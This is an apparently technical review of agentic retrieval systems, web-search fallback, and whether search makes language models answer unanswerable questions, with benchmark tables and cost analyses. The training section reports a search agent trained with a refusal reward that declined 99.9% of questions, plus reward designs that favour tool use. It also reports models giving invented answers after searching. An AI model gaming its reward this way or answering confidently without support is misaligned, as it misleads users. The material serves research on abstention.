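Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, compared an agent with a pipeline that adds three modules to plain RAG:

1. A router compares the question with sample questions and decides whether to search at all.
2. A rewriter, GPT-4o, drafts a short passage that might answer the question, and the system searches with that draft.
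3. A reranker reorders the 20 most similar documents.

The agent's only tool searched the same knowledge base. The agent decided whether to search, how to word the query and whether to search again. Neither system had web access. The four test sets covered finance questions, posts from an English grammar forum, real Google queries (Natural Questions) and factual claims to check against Wikipedia (FEVER). Their knowledge bases ranged from about 40,000 to 5.4 million documents.

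| Test | Plain RAG | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search: finance (F1) | 66.7 | 95.7 | **98.8** |
| Deciding whether to search: grammar (F1) | 66.7 | 96.6 | **99.8** |
| Deciding whether to search: Wikipedia claims (F1) | 66.7 | **87.9** | 64.6 |
| Rewriting the query, average of four sets (NDCG@10) | 50.3 | 52.8 | **55.6** |
| Choosing the best documents, average of two sets (NDCG@10) | 45.5 | **49.5** | 43.9 |

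The first three rows come from tests with equal numbers of relevant and off-topic questions. F1 here combines precision, the share of searches that were for relevant questions, with recall, the share of relevant questions that led to a search. Plain RAG always searches, so its precision is 50%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 66.7.

NDCG@10 measures how high the relevant documents rank in the first ten results. A relevant document at rank i adds 1/log(1 + i) to a sum, and the score is that sum divided by the best possible sum. If the only relevant document comes third, the score is log 2 / log 4 = 0.5, or 50 on the table's scale.

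The agent recognized relevant questions almost perfectly when the subject was narrow. With Wikipedia claims, it searched for only 49.3% of those it should have looked up and judged the rest from memory, although its instructions warned that its knowledge might be outdated. These results indicate that the agent searched too rarely, although Ferrazzi and colleagues describe the error as searching too often. Recall of 49.3% and an F1 of 64.6 imply that about 94% of its searches were appropriate.

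This kind of error would also disable a web fallback, because an agent that never searches the knowledge base can't discover that the answer is missing. An assistant for the Ardle 3 is closer to the grammar forum, because questions about this pump are easy to recognize.

The agent's lead in query rewriting came mostly from Natural Questions, where the agent scored 51.7 and the pipeline 43.9. On the finance and grammar questions, both systems did slightly worse than plain RAG, which searched with the user's original words.

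The agent ranked last at choosing documents. In principle it could make up for having no reranker by searching again, but it did so on only 10% of questions, and on average 53% of the documents it then received were repeats. Its prompt may partly explain this, since it included instructions not to repeat actions unnecessarily and to answer once the agent saw relevant documents.

The agent also used 2.7 times as many input tokens as the pipeline on finance questions and 3.6 times as many on grammar questions, and it took 1.4 to 1.5 times as long. On a finance question, the agent took 10.2 seconds against the pipeline's 9.0 with GPT-4.1 nano, and 94 seconds against 63 with Qwen3-32B. The pipeline spent nearly half of its time rewriting the query. Skipping that step would have made it faster and lowered its score for choosing documents only from 49.5 to 48.0.

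Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend a combination in which the agent decides whether to search and how to word the query, and a separate reranker chooses the documents. Their scores mostly measure retrieval. For the final answers, they tested only whether larger versions of Qwen3 helped one design more than the other, and found that both improved by similar amounts.

### A planner with a local agent and a web agent

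HierSearch, the system that Tan and colleagues built, does let a model choose between a knowledge base and the live web. It has three agents, all based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that is now several generations old:

- The **local agent** can search passages, search a graph of facts extracted from them, and fetch the passages that mention a given name.
- The **web agent** can query a search engine and open pages.
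- The **planner** can call the local agent, the web agent or both, and it writes the final answer. Its instructions tell it to trust the local agent if the two conflict.

A filter between the levels passes along the evidence most similar to each agent's reasoning and conclusion. Without it, the planner tended to copy the other agents' conclusions, including wrong ones.

Tan and colleagues trained the local and web agents first and then the planner, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from a score for each. The reward R was:

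- 0 if the output broke the required format
- the F1 word overlap between the answer and the reference, if they shared any words
- 0.1 × t/T if they shared no words, where T is the number of tools the agent has and t is the number it used

A web agent that gave a completely wrong answer therefore received a reward of 0.05 if it had only searched and 0.1 if it had also opened a page. This bonus encouraged it to explore. As with Search-R1's reward, however, "I don't know" earned no more than a wrong answer, so the agents had no reason to decline to answer.

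Tan and colleagues trained the agents separately because a single agent with all five tools underused the web. Local searches succeeded more often, so the reward favored them. After 290 training steps, only 18.5% of the single agent's search calls used web tools. On Natural Questions, its web searches found the reference answer for 23.5% of questions, compared with 81.3% for HierSearch.

The table gives the percentage of exact matches on six benchmarks, each with 340 to 400 questions. MuSiQue and HotpotQA have multi-step questions, OmniEval covers finance in Chinese, and BioASQ and PubMedQA cover medicine. DeepSeek-R1 is a general reasoning model, R1-Searcher is an agent trained to search a local collection, and DeepResearcher is an agent trained to search the web.

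| System | Sources | MuSiQue | OmniEval | BioASQ | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Local only | 26.0 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 28.5 | 29.8 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Web only | 22.5 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 26.8 | 26.5 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Both, in parallel | 26.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 23.8 | 28.5 | 40.3 |
| R1-Searcher | Local only | 44.5 | 2.9 | 34.1 | 44.5 | 48.3 | 64.0 |
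| R1-Searcher | Both, in parallel | 46.5 | 2.7 | 33.8 | 44.8 | 47.8 | 66.3 |
| DeepResearcher | Web only | 30.0 | 2.4 | 28.8 | 41.5 | 39.5 | 56.3 |
| DeepResearcher | Both, in parallel | 33.8 | 6.4 | 32.9 | 46.3 | 45.8 | 64.8 |
| Corrective RAG | Grader chooses | 26.5 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 41.5 |
| One agent, all tools | Agent chooses | 46.0 | 7.7 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 42.0 | 67.5 |
| HierSearch | Planner chooses | **53.0** | **10.7** | **49.9** | **57.0** | **53.3** | **71.8** |

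HierSearch scored highest on every benchmark. Adding web search to R1-Searcher's local search barely changed its scores, which ranged from 0.5 points lower to 2.3 points higher. Adding local search to DeepResearcher raised its scores by 3.8 to 8.5 points.

The large gap between HierSearch and Corrective RAG doesn't show how much an agent's choices add over a fixed trigger, because the systems differ in many other ways. Corrective RAG's scores are all within 1.5 points of DeepSeek-R1's with parallel search, which suggests that the model writing the answers mattered more than how the system chose its sources. Exact match also favors systems trained to give short answers. On BioASQ, DeepSeek-R1 with local search matched the reference exactly on 6.2% of questions but had an average word overlap of 24.1%.

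Tan and colleagues measured what each source contributed by returning an empty result whenever the planner called one of the two agents. The table shows the resulting drop in exact match, in percentage points.

| Removed | MuSiQue | OmniEval | BioASQ | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web agent | 5.5 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Local agent | 23.3 | 7.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 6.8 |

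Even without the web, HierSearch scored 55.5% on Natural Questions, well above R1-Searcher with both the web and the local collection. So most of its advantage on this benchmark came from searching the local collection well and using the results.

Web search added little because Tan and colleagues had built knowledge bases with few gaps. Wikipedia and the medical literature were too large to turn into graphs, so the researchers sampled them, deliberately including passages directly related to the test questions, along with similar passages that could mislead. Only OmniEval kept its original collection, and the 0.8 points lost there amount to three of 373 questions.

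In the search records for Natural Questions, the local results contained the reference answer for 94.25% of questions, the web results for 81.25%, and both for 77.75%. At least one source therefore contained it for 94.25 + 81.25 − 77.75 = 97.75% of questions, so the web supplied an answer that the local search had missed for only 3.5%, or 14 of 400 questions. A company whose manual lacks the answer to 30% of customers' questions would probably gain much more from web search, but this experiment doesn't measure how much.

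### Agents for company documents

Google's and Microsoft's agents search only an organization's own collections, so their results concern repeated searching and not web fallback.

The Google system searches again when a checking agent finds its context insufficient. According to Rashtchian and Juan, other agents plan which collections to search and turn the request into several queries. The checking agent reads a draft answer along with the retrieved passages, and it can also conclude that a collection is irrelevant. In their example, a doctor asks for a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the checking agent requests a search on "rashes" or "adverse events".

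Rashtchian and Juan report that an agentic system was up to 34% more accurate than standard RAG on factual questions. Adding three irrelevant collections barely lowered accuracy and changed the response time by less than 3% on average. The response-time comparison is between two versions of the agentic system, so it doesn't measure how much slower the system is than standard RAG.

Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG*, describe Microsoft's system, which adds a loop to an existing company search engine. The model has four tools:

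- **search** takes up to five queries at once and returns up to ten short results for each
- **find** looks for words within one document
- **open** shows up to 1,800 lines of a document
- **summarize** condenses the conversation when it approaches 128,000 tokens, keeping the sources that the model marks as useful

After 15 rounds, the model must answer from whatever it has found. A developer adding a web fallback would need to change this rule, since 15 unsuccessful rounds could mean that the answer isn't in the collection.

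Suresh and colleagues tested the agent on 150 questions about company filings that average 143 pages. It answered 92.0% correctly, compared with 24.2% for traditional RAG and 94.0% for a model given the right pages. On 200 real customer-support questions with expert-written reference answers, it scored 0.96 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.85 for the better of two ordinary searches.

A third test measured how much of the relevant material the system ranked first, using 861 questions from online forums and a collection of long web pages. The agent scored 49.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 43.5% with GPT-5 mini, while a single search scored 8.4%. Microsoft's search engine sacrifices some quality for speed and scale, which makes the agent's gain look larger than it is. The best embedding model scored 27.8% without an agent.

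Searching repeatedly helped Microsoft's agent much more than the one Ferrazzi and colleagues tested. Microsoft's agent could open long documents and look inside them, while the other could only run the same kind of search again. The models and prompts also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies which difference caused the gap.

*Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a Salesforce system that prepares reports for salespeople about potential customers. A planner divides each report into steps and assigns each step to either an agent that searches the web or one that searches customer records, internal documents and staff messages. Before it starts, each agent lists what it needs to find, and it continues until it has found it.

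The researchers scored ten reports against 124 questions that a salesperson might need answered. With web search only, a version using GPT-4.1 gave detailed, usable answers to 71.9% of the questions, and adding internal sources raised this to 82.1%. Two other research systems gained about 8 percentage points each from adding them. These results measure the benefit of adding private documents to web search, not of adding web search as a fallback.

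Removing the explicit stopping criteria lowered the score from 82.1% to 73.7%. The average number of web calls fell from 327 to 224 and internal calls from 90 to 64, so the agents were stopping too soon without the criteria. Agents can also search too much, which the next section covers.

### Answering before reading

An agent can find the right document and then answer without opening it. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, studied 12,000 runs on multi-step questions. Their agents had a search tool that returned short extracts from five passages and a reading tool that returned the full text of one. The passages came from fixed Wikipedia-style collections, and the agents had no web access.

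The researchers then added a rule that rejected any answer an agent gave before opening a passage, and told the agent to read one first. As a comparison, they pasted the top passage into the conversation at the same point without asking the agent to open it. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini, with 1,000 questions per benchmark.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that opened no passage, minimal reasoning | 21.5% | 26.1% | 61.7% |
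| Accuracy, minimal reasoning | 79.6% | 64.4% | 34.2% |
| Accuracy with the reading rule | 82.8% | 69.7% | 43.6% |
| Accuracy with the passage pasted in | 79.5% | 57.0% | 38.1% |
| Accuracy, medium reasoning, no rule | 90.8% | 88.8% | 67.1% |

The reading rule helped on all three benchmarks, raising accuracy by 14.9 to 19.9 points on the questions where the agent had originally opened nothing. Merely telling the agent to read made it skip reading less often but didn't raise accuracy as much. Pasting in the text helped less than the rule or did harm. Roh and Han suggest that choosing to read a passage makes the model use it better, though they don't consider this proven.

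Setting the model to reason for longer helped much more than the rule did. At medium reasoning effort, the rule no longer helped. In a smaller test of 100 questions per benchmark, the rule changed accuracy by 0, −7 and −4 points, because the extra reading sometimes used up the agent's ten permitted rounds. But more reasoning doesn't always lead to more reading. When given a budget of 1,024 tokens for thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash skipped reading more often on every benchmark, including 42.6 points more often on MuSiQue, and gave fewer correct answers.

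Web search engines also return short extracts, so the same problem probably affects a web fallback. An assistant could read "3-year warranty" in an extract from a retailer's page and repeat it without opening the manufacturer's page, which gives the current term of five years. Developers can check for this without reference answers by counting the logged runs in which the assistant searches and then answers without opening a result.

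### Searches, tokens and time

Tan and colleagues estimated how long several designs take on MuSiQue, using average durations of 0.044 seconds for a local search, 2.30 for a web search, 3.16 for opening a web page and 0.0126 for each generated token. The averages per question are below. PrefRAG is an earlier method that searches the web only when the local results seem inadequate, and WebThinker is a general reasoning model with instructions for web research.

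| System | Web use | Local searches | Web searches | Pages opened | Tokens generated | Seconds | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefRAG | Fallback | 2.1 | 0.05 | – | 1,077 | 13.6 | 33.8% |
| Corrective RAG | Fallback | 1.0 | 0.7 | – | 1,821 | 24.6 | 26.5% |
| R1-Searcher | Parallel | 4.3 | 2.1 | – | 298 | 8.8 | 46.5% |
| WebThinker | Parallel | 5.7 | 2.9 | 25.4 | 4,277 | 140.8 | 33.0% |
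| One agent, all tools | Agent chooses | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 335 | 10.0 | 46.0% |
| HierSearch | Planner chooses | 3.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 409 | 14.8 | **53.0%** |

A web search takes about 50 times as long as a local one, so an agent can, without noticeable delay, try several wordings in the knowledge base before going to the web. HierSearch's local searches took about 0.2 of its 14.8 seconds, while searching the web and fetching pages took 9.5. In Corrective RAG, the model spent about 23 of the 24.6 seconds generating text, so shortening its reasoning would have saved more time than a better rule for when to search the web.

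The two fallback methods had the same collections, but Corrective RAG made 0.7 web searches per question and PrefRAG made 0.05. If the local collection held most of the answers, as its construction suggests, many of Corrective RAG's web searches were unnecessary. HierSearch averaged about one web search per question, so it didn't search the web only to fill gaps in the local collection either. The example in its planner's instructions begins by calling both agents.

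The enterprise systems use more resources, partly because their tasks are harder. Microsoft's agent made 4.5 to 4.8 tool calls per forum question and used 52,300 tokens, 2.6 times as many as a single search. On the financial filings it used 114,800 tokens, 7.8 times as many as a single search. Letting it send several queries in one call cut the number of calls from 6.8 to 4.8 with little change in accuracy. The Salesforce system took 47 minutes per report when it ran steps in parallel and 222 minutes when it ran them one at a time.

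Web queries can also reveal private facts. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) found that an observer who saw only the web queries of an agent based on a small model could infer at least part of a private company fact in 34.0% of runs.

Suresh and colleagues limit the expense by sending simple questions to ordinary RAG and only complex ones to the agent, and they report promising early results from pre-release trials. For the Ardle 3, a question about cleaning the filter could be handled with a single search of the manual. Only a question that the search fails to answer, such as the one about the warranty, would need the agent.

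## Does web search make models answer questions they should decline?

Yes, although the size of the effect depends on the model. Search makes models much better at answering questions that have answers but, on average, less likely to decline questions that have none. In the main comparison, correct abstention fell by about seven percentage points, with one small model accounting for most of the drop. Telling models that a question may be unanswerable raised abstention by more than search had lowered it, and reduced accuracy by less than two points. Agents built on 2026 models did worse on multi-step questions, partly because many used up their searches and never replied.

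Unanswerable questions trigger a web fallback, just as knowledge gaps do. The Ardle 3 has no solar panel, for example, but a customer's question about replacing one would go to the web along with a question about the warranty.

### The same models with and without search

Researchers at Apple and Duke University tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 for *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. Their 1,188 questions are half answerable and half unanswerable, in three categories:

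- **Answer unknown** (292 questions): "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"
- **False premise** (384): "How many eggs do tigers lay?"
- **Underspecified** (512): "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state.

The researchers matched the two halves for meaning and length, so the topic alone wouldn't reveal which questions to decline. The answerable counterpart of the tiger question, for example, asks how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. They also removed questions that had become answerable since they were written. Models could search a 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times per question. On unanswerable questions, a reply counted as correct if the model declined to answer, asked for clarification or pointed out the mistaken assumption.

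| | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, search | Correct abstention, no search | Correct abstention, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7% | 60.2% | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise | 50.8% | 65.3% | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Underspecified | 73.8% | 80.6% | 27.7% | 22.0% |
| **Average** | **55.5%** | **68.8%** | **54.7%** | **47.7%** |

With web search, accuracy rose by 13.3 percentage points and correct abstention fell by 7.0 points. The paper's text reports these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, relative to the scores without search. Which category had the largest drop in correct abstention also depends on the unit. The researchers single out underspecified questions, where it fell by about a fifth in relative terms, but it fell by the most points (8.9) on questions with false premises.

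The effect of search varied widely between models. Hermes 3 3B, a small open model, correctly declined 60.8% of unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. For the other eight models, the average fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, while their accuracy rose from 58.0% to 70.7%. Kimi K2 declined slightly more often with search. The nine models' scores without search average 53.6%, not the stated 54.7%, so the overall drop is nearer six points than seven.

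If a correct answer and a correct refusal count equally, search helps the average model unless about two thirds or more of its questions are unanswerable. Individual failures can still be bad. When asked for the latest coordinates of the lost city of Atlantis, Kimi K2 without search replied that nobody has shown the city existed. After one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania. When asked to list two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o mini without search explained that dragons are mythical. With search, it named two species of water dragon that might eat the rat.

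More searching made o4-mini, a reasoning model, worse at declining questions it should not answer. The researchers raised the number of search rounds it was allowed from 0 to 19, this time with the model's own search tool. Correct abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3% over that range. The model's average score over both halves of the test rose from 57.4% to 60.9% by the third round and then stopped improving.

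### Wikipedia against the live web

The researchers then gave six of the models four sources to search. The first row below is the average for the same six models without search.

| Source | Accuracy | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 59.8% | 52.5% |
| Wikipedia, 2025 copy | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Wikipedia, 2018 copy | 71.1% | 47.9% |
| Web pages in a fixed collection, without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% |
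| Live web search | **72.3%** | **46.5%** |

Live web search had the highest accuracy and the lowest abstention rate. Compared with current Wikipedia, it scored 0.9 points higher on answerable questions and 3.7 points lower on unanswerable ones. Many of the answerable questions came from benchmarks built on Wikipedia, so the web had little to add. The tradeoff would probably be better for a company's help assistant, which needs information that Wikipedia lacks, such as the Ardle 3's warranty.

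The fixed collection of web pages was the noisiest source, yet models declined about as often with it as with current Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that consistently poor results may help a model recognize that a question has no answer. This is harder to recognize with the live web, which usually has something that looks like an answer.

### Pages rarely say that something is unknown

The researchers' explanation is that people seldom write down what isn't known. For example, there is probably no web page stating that the Ardle 3 lacks a solar panel. A model can then mistake an unanswerable question for one that needs more searching.

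To test this, they had a language model label each retrieved document as negative if it gave a reason to decline, for instance by stating that nobody knows the answer or that the question is flawed. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions were negative, depending on the model. The researchers call the rest positive, though the labeling prompt asked only about reasons to decline, so this group probably includes irrelevant documents as well as misleading ones. Correct abstention rose steeply with the share of negative documents:

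| Documents retrieved | Correct abstention, range over six models |
|---|---|
| Only positive | 16–20% |
| At least as many positive as negative | 36–57% |
| More negative than positive | 72–84% |
| Only negative | 89–99% |

The comparison doesn't prove that the documents caused the refusals. Famous unsolved problems and popular myths have pages explaining that they are unsolved or false, and models may already know to decline those questions. The deleted-article experiment described earlier adds some support for a causal effect. In it, Chandradevan and colleagues found that 65% of the wrong answers agents gave with the ordinary search tool copied words from an irrelevant passage they had just retrieved.

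Earlier turns in a conversation also affect whether a model declines. GPT-4o mini was less likely to decline an unanswerable question after several answerable ones, and a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions had a similar effect. After a run of unanswerable questions, it declined about as often or slightly more often. A customer who asks three ordinary questions about the Ardle 3 and then asks about its solar panel is therefore more likely to get an answer when the model should decline.

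### Tokens per correctness

To compare what models spend on searching with what they gain, the researchers defined a measure called tokens per correctness. Each question has a cost:

cost = g + 0.25x + 500s

Here g is the number of tokens the model generates, x is the number of tokens it reads, including the retrieved text, and s is the number of searches. The weights are meant to reflect prices, so reading a token costs a quarter as much as generating one and a search costs as much as 500 generated tokens. Then:

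tokens per correctness = total cost of all questions / number of correct replies

A correct reply is a right answer to an answerable question or a refusal of an unanswerable one. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an assistant gets ten questions, five of them unanswerable, and its score is the number of weighted tokens it uses per question handled correctly. Each generated token counts as 1, each token read as 0.25, and each search as 500. Without search, the assistant reads 200 tokens and generates 100 per question, which comes to 50 + 100 = 150 per question and 1,500 for all ten. If it handles six correctly, its score is 1,500/6 = 250. With one search per question, it reads 1,000 tokens and generates 150, which comes to 250 + 150 + 500 = 900 per question and 9,000 for all ten. If it handles seven correctly, its score is 9,000/7 ≈ 1,286. Search adds 7,500 weighted tokens for one more correct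 reply.

Search doubled the average score across the nine models, from 382 to 765. The six-model average reached 2,607 with the noisy web collection, compared with 733 with current Wikipedia, because models kept searching when results were poor. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled its score, from 517 to 1,492, while accuracy rose by 0.5 points and correct abstention fell by 1.2. OpenAI's deep research version of the same model, which searches at length before writing a report, scored about 38,900.

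These figures understate the price of searching. The researchers derived the weight of 500 from a price of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million generated tokens, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens. With the corrected weight, the assistant in the example would score about 12,500 with search instead of 1,286. The measure also treats a needless refusal and a confident wrong answer the same, since neither adds a correct reply. This makes it a poor guide where wrong answers cause harm.

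A second calculation does not use prices. For each correct reply, the researchers removed the last searches one at a time to find the fewest that would still have given a correct reply. Six models averaged 0.62 searches when 0.36 would have been enough. That is about 70% too many, or about one unnecessary search for every four questions.

### Prompts that restore abstention

The researchers tried four remedies that need no training, again with six models searching current Wikipedia:

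1. **An instruction.** The prompt warns that the question may be unanswerable and tells the model to reply "I don't know" in that case.
2. **Examples.** The prompt adds a few worked cases, such as declining to name the US president in 2050 but answering for 2010.
3. **A self-check.** Before answering, the model classifies the question as answerable or not.
4. **Added documents.** A language model writes ten short articles per question explaining why the information is unavailable, and the researchers put them in the collection.

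| Remedy | Accuracy | Change in points | Correct abstention | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | – | 50.2% | – |
| Instruction | 69.9% | −1.5 | 60.2% | +10.0 |
| Examples | 69.6% | −1.8 | 63.4% | +13.2 |
| Self-check | 69.9% | −1.5 | 61.5% | +11.3 |
| Added documents | 70.9% | −0.5 | 53.8% | +3.6 |

All three prompting methods raised abstention well above the 52.5% that the same models reached without search. The researchers didn't test these prompts without search, so we don't know whether search would still have lowered abstention when the prompts were used. The examples used in one method also resemble some of the test questions, which may inflate that method's results.

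Adding documents helped least, probably because they ranked too low in the search results. A developer can't add documents to the live web anyway, and a document stating that information is unavailable would be false for every question that has an answer.

The right choice depends on the share of users' questions that are unanswerable, which was half in the test. If the share is only 5%, the examples add 0.05 × 13.2 ≈ 0.7 points on unanswerable questions and lose 0.95 × 1.8 ≈ 1.7 on answerable ones, so the assistant gives fewer correct replies overall. The gain and loss are equal at a share of about 12%. For a developer who considers a wrong answer worse than a refusal, the examples would be worth using at a lower share. The effect also differs by model. The plain instruction raised Qwen3-235B's abstention by 16.3 points without reducing its accuracy, while it raised Llama 3.3 70B's abstention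 by 17.2 points and lowered its accuracy by 5.5 points.

Encouraging refusals can also stop a model from searching when it should. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested models on questions about events after their training. Without search, five commercial models correctly declined 43% to 77% of these questions, and they declined at most 0.5% of questions about things they knew. With search available, the models should look up the answers, but Mistral Small sometimes recognized that it lacked the answer and declined without searching. For a web fallback, a safer prompt would therefore have the model decline based on whether any source could answer the question, not whether the model knows the answer.

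### Multi-step questions and 2026 models

In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models on 889 questions that take two to five steps, one of which is unanswerable. That step can come first, in the middle or last. For the Ardle 3, a question with the unanswerable step first would be "Which city is home to the company that makes the Ardle 3's solar panel?" Asking where a company is based sounds reasonable, so a model may start looking for the company before it checks whether the panel exists.

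Each model got every question once without search and once with up to eight searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The prompt didn't mention declining, and the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning. A refusal counted as correct only if it gave the right reason. In the table, "answered anyway" means the model accepted the flawed step and gave an answer.

| Model | Declined correctly, no search | Declined correctly, search | Answered anyway, no search | Answered anyway, search | Used up its searches |
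|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 52.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 47.4% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.8% | 24.0% | 58.7% | 39.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.5% | 18.7% | 60.6% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 47.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 32.5% | 29.5% | 59.3% | 59.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6% | 17.0% | 64.2% | 35.1% | 47.0% |
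| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 68.8% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.1% | 15.6% | 72.0% | 32.5% | 51.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5% | 13.8% | 74.6% | 35.5% | 50.4% |

With search, the average rate of correct refusals fell from 33.1% to 23.0%, and the rate fell for every model except Qwen3.5-397B. Xie and colleagues gave each model the same questions with and without search, so they could also count the changes in each direction. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly declined 352 questions without search. With search, it got about 151 of those wrong and correctly declined about 37 that it had previously gotten wrong, for a total of 238. Across the ten models, search turned between 20.4% and 67.3% of correct refusals into failures, and between 4.2% and 16.9% of failures into correct refusals.

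However, most of these models didn't answer more often with search. Only GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-35B did, and the average share of questions answered anyway fell from 60.6% to 43.8%. On average, 31.2% of runs ended when the agent had used all eight searches without writing a reply. The test gave agents no further chance to answer, but a real product would have to handle these cases somehow. Microsoft's agent, described earlier, must answer after 15 rounds. A rule like that could turn many of these unfinished runs into invented answers unless it also lets the agent decline.

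All ten models did best when the flaw came in the last step, correctly refusing 32.2% of the time on average, compared with 16.6% for a flaw in the first step and 11.2% for one in the middle. They also all did best on false premises, which a retrieved page can contradict, and worst on underspecified questions, where none correctly refused more than 11.6% of the time. Deciding to stop was harder for the models than explaining why, since they gave the right reason 85% to 98% of the time when they did decline. In 118 runs, GLM-5.1 retrieved a document that justified declining, but in 42% of those runs it kept searching and then answered.

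Several features of the test limit how well its results apply to products. All its questions are unanswerable, so it can't show whether a model declines questions it should answer. Models might have noticed more of the flaws with extended reasoning, although extra reasoning didn't help o4-mini decline. When the researchers checked 89 questions by hand, nine failed their quality criteria. The age of the Wikipedia copy seems to matter little, since Qwen3.5-397B scored 44.4% with a 2019 copy and 42.9% with the 2018 one.

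### Training search agents to decline

Most search agents learn from a reward that gives credit for correct answers but none for "I don't know." *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained to search under such a reward, using 80 multi-step questions and a prompt that allowed both to decline. With training, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 51.3%, while the share of questions declined fell from 18.8% to 3.7%.

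Simply rewarding refusals works badly, because declining is much easier than searching. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, a 7-billion-parameter model with no prior training in how to search declined 99.9% of questions when trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.05 for a refusal. The problem was milder when the model was first trained to search. With a refusal reward of 0.2, it declined 23.9% of questions, and its accuracy fell from 55.2% to 48.8%.

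Mixing unanswerable questions into the training set also did not reliably teach models to decline. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the model without prior training declined 52.2% of test questions, and the one with prior training declined 1.8%.

Better methods reward a refusal only when the model was unlikely to succeed. Liu and colleagues have the model attempt each training question eight times and pay 0.5 for "I don't know" only if none of the attempts is correct. They mostly switch this payment off early in training, so the model first learns to search. They also withhold it when the eight attempts give many different answers, which suggests that the model is still exploring. *To Answer or to Abstain* sets a separate refusal reward for each question:

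refusal reward = 1 − p^γ

Here p is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly, and γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, declining earns a higher reward than answering whenever p is below 50%. With γ = 0.2, the value that worked best, it does only when p is below about 25%. Another adjustment lowers the reward if the model starts refusing more than expected.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler training reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the Comprehensive RAG Benchmark's scoring rule. The table compares each method with the same kind of training without a reward for declining. The figures are averages over three or four benchmarks.

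| Method | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, new method | Accuracy when attempting, ordinary training | Accuracy when attempting, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAPO, 7B model | 51.7% | 50.5% | 51.7% | 57.8% |
| *To Answer or to Abstain*, 7B model | 55.2% | 52.9% | 55.9% | 66.2% |
| TruthRL, 8B model | 52.2% | 44.4% | 52.3% | 70.3% |

TruthRL lost the most correct answers but also reduced wrong answers the most, from 47.7% of questions to 18.8%. The researchers gave its model retrieved text instead of having it run its own searches, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others. Liu and colleagues also checked whether their model declined the right questions. The model with ordinary training got about 77% of the declined questions wrong, so up to a quarter of the refusals may have replaced a correct answer.

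Other methods train related skills. *KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) trains an agent to recognize when to rely on its memory, when to rely on retrieved text and when to decline, by having it imitate a copy of itself that is given the correct choice. *SAAS* (2026) trains models to avoid unnecessary searches. This cut redundant searches to 6.3% of search steps, compared with 14.8% for the next-best method.

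None of this shows that training would fix a web fallback. The experiments in Liu et al. and *To Answer or to Abstain* used small models, a fixed copy of Wikipedia and test questions that all have answers. Their agents learned to decline questions that were too hard for them, which is a different skill from noticing that a question has no answer because the Ardle 3 has no solar panel. An agent trained to decline when Wikipedia fails might also give up too early on the live web, where another search could find the answer.

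## Are web-based answers supported by their sources, and are the sources right?

Web-based answers are only partly supported by their sources, and the sources are only partly right. Three 2026 audits covered Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above the search results. The cited pages supported between about half and 89% of the claims, depending on the questions and on how much of each page the auditors checked. Good support is weak evidence that a whole answer is right, because pages can be outdated or wrong, and models usually repeat what a page states even when it contradicts what they learned in training.

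### What an agent sees before it opens a page

Search services usually return a ranked list of pages, each with a title, a web address and a short extract called a snippet. The agent can answer from this list, search again or open a page. If it answers straight away, the snippets are its only evidence. It chooses which page to open by snippet and rank.

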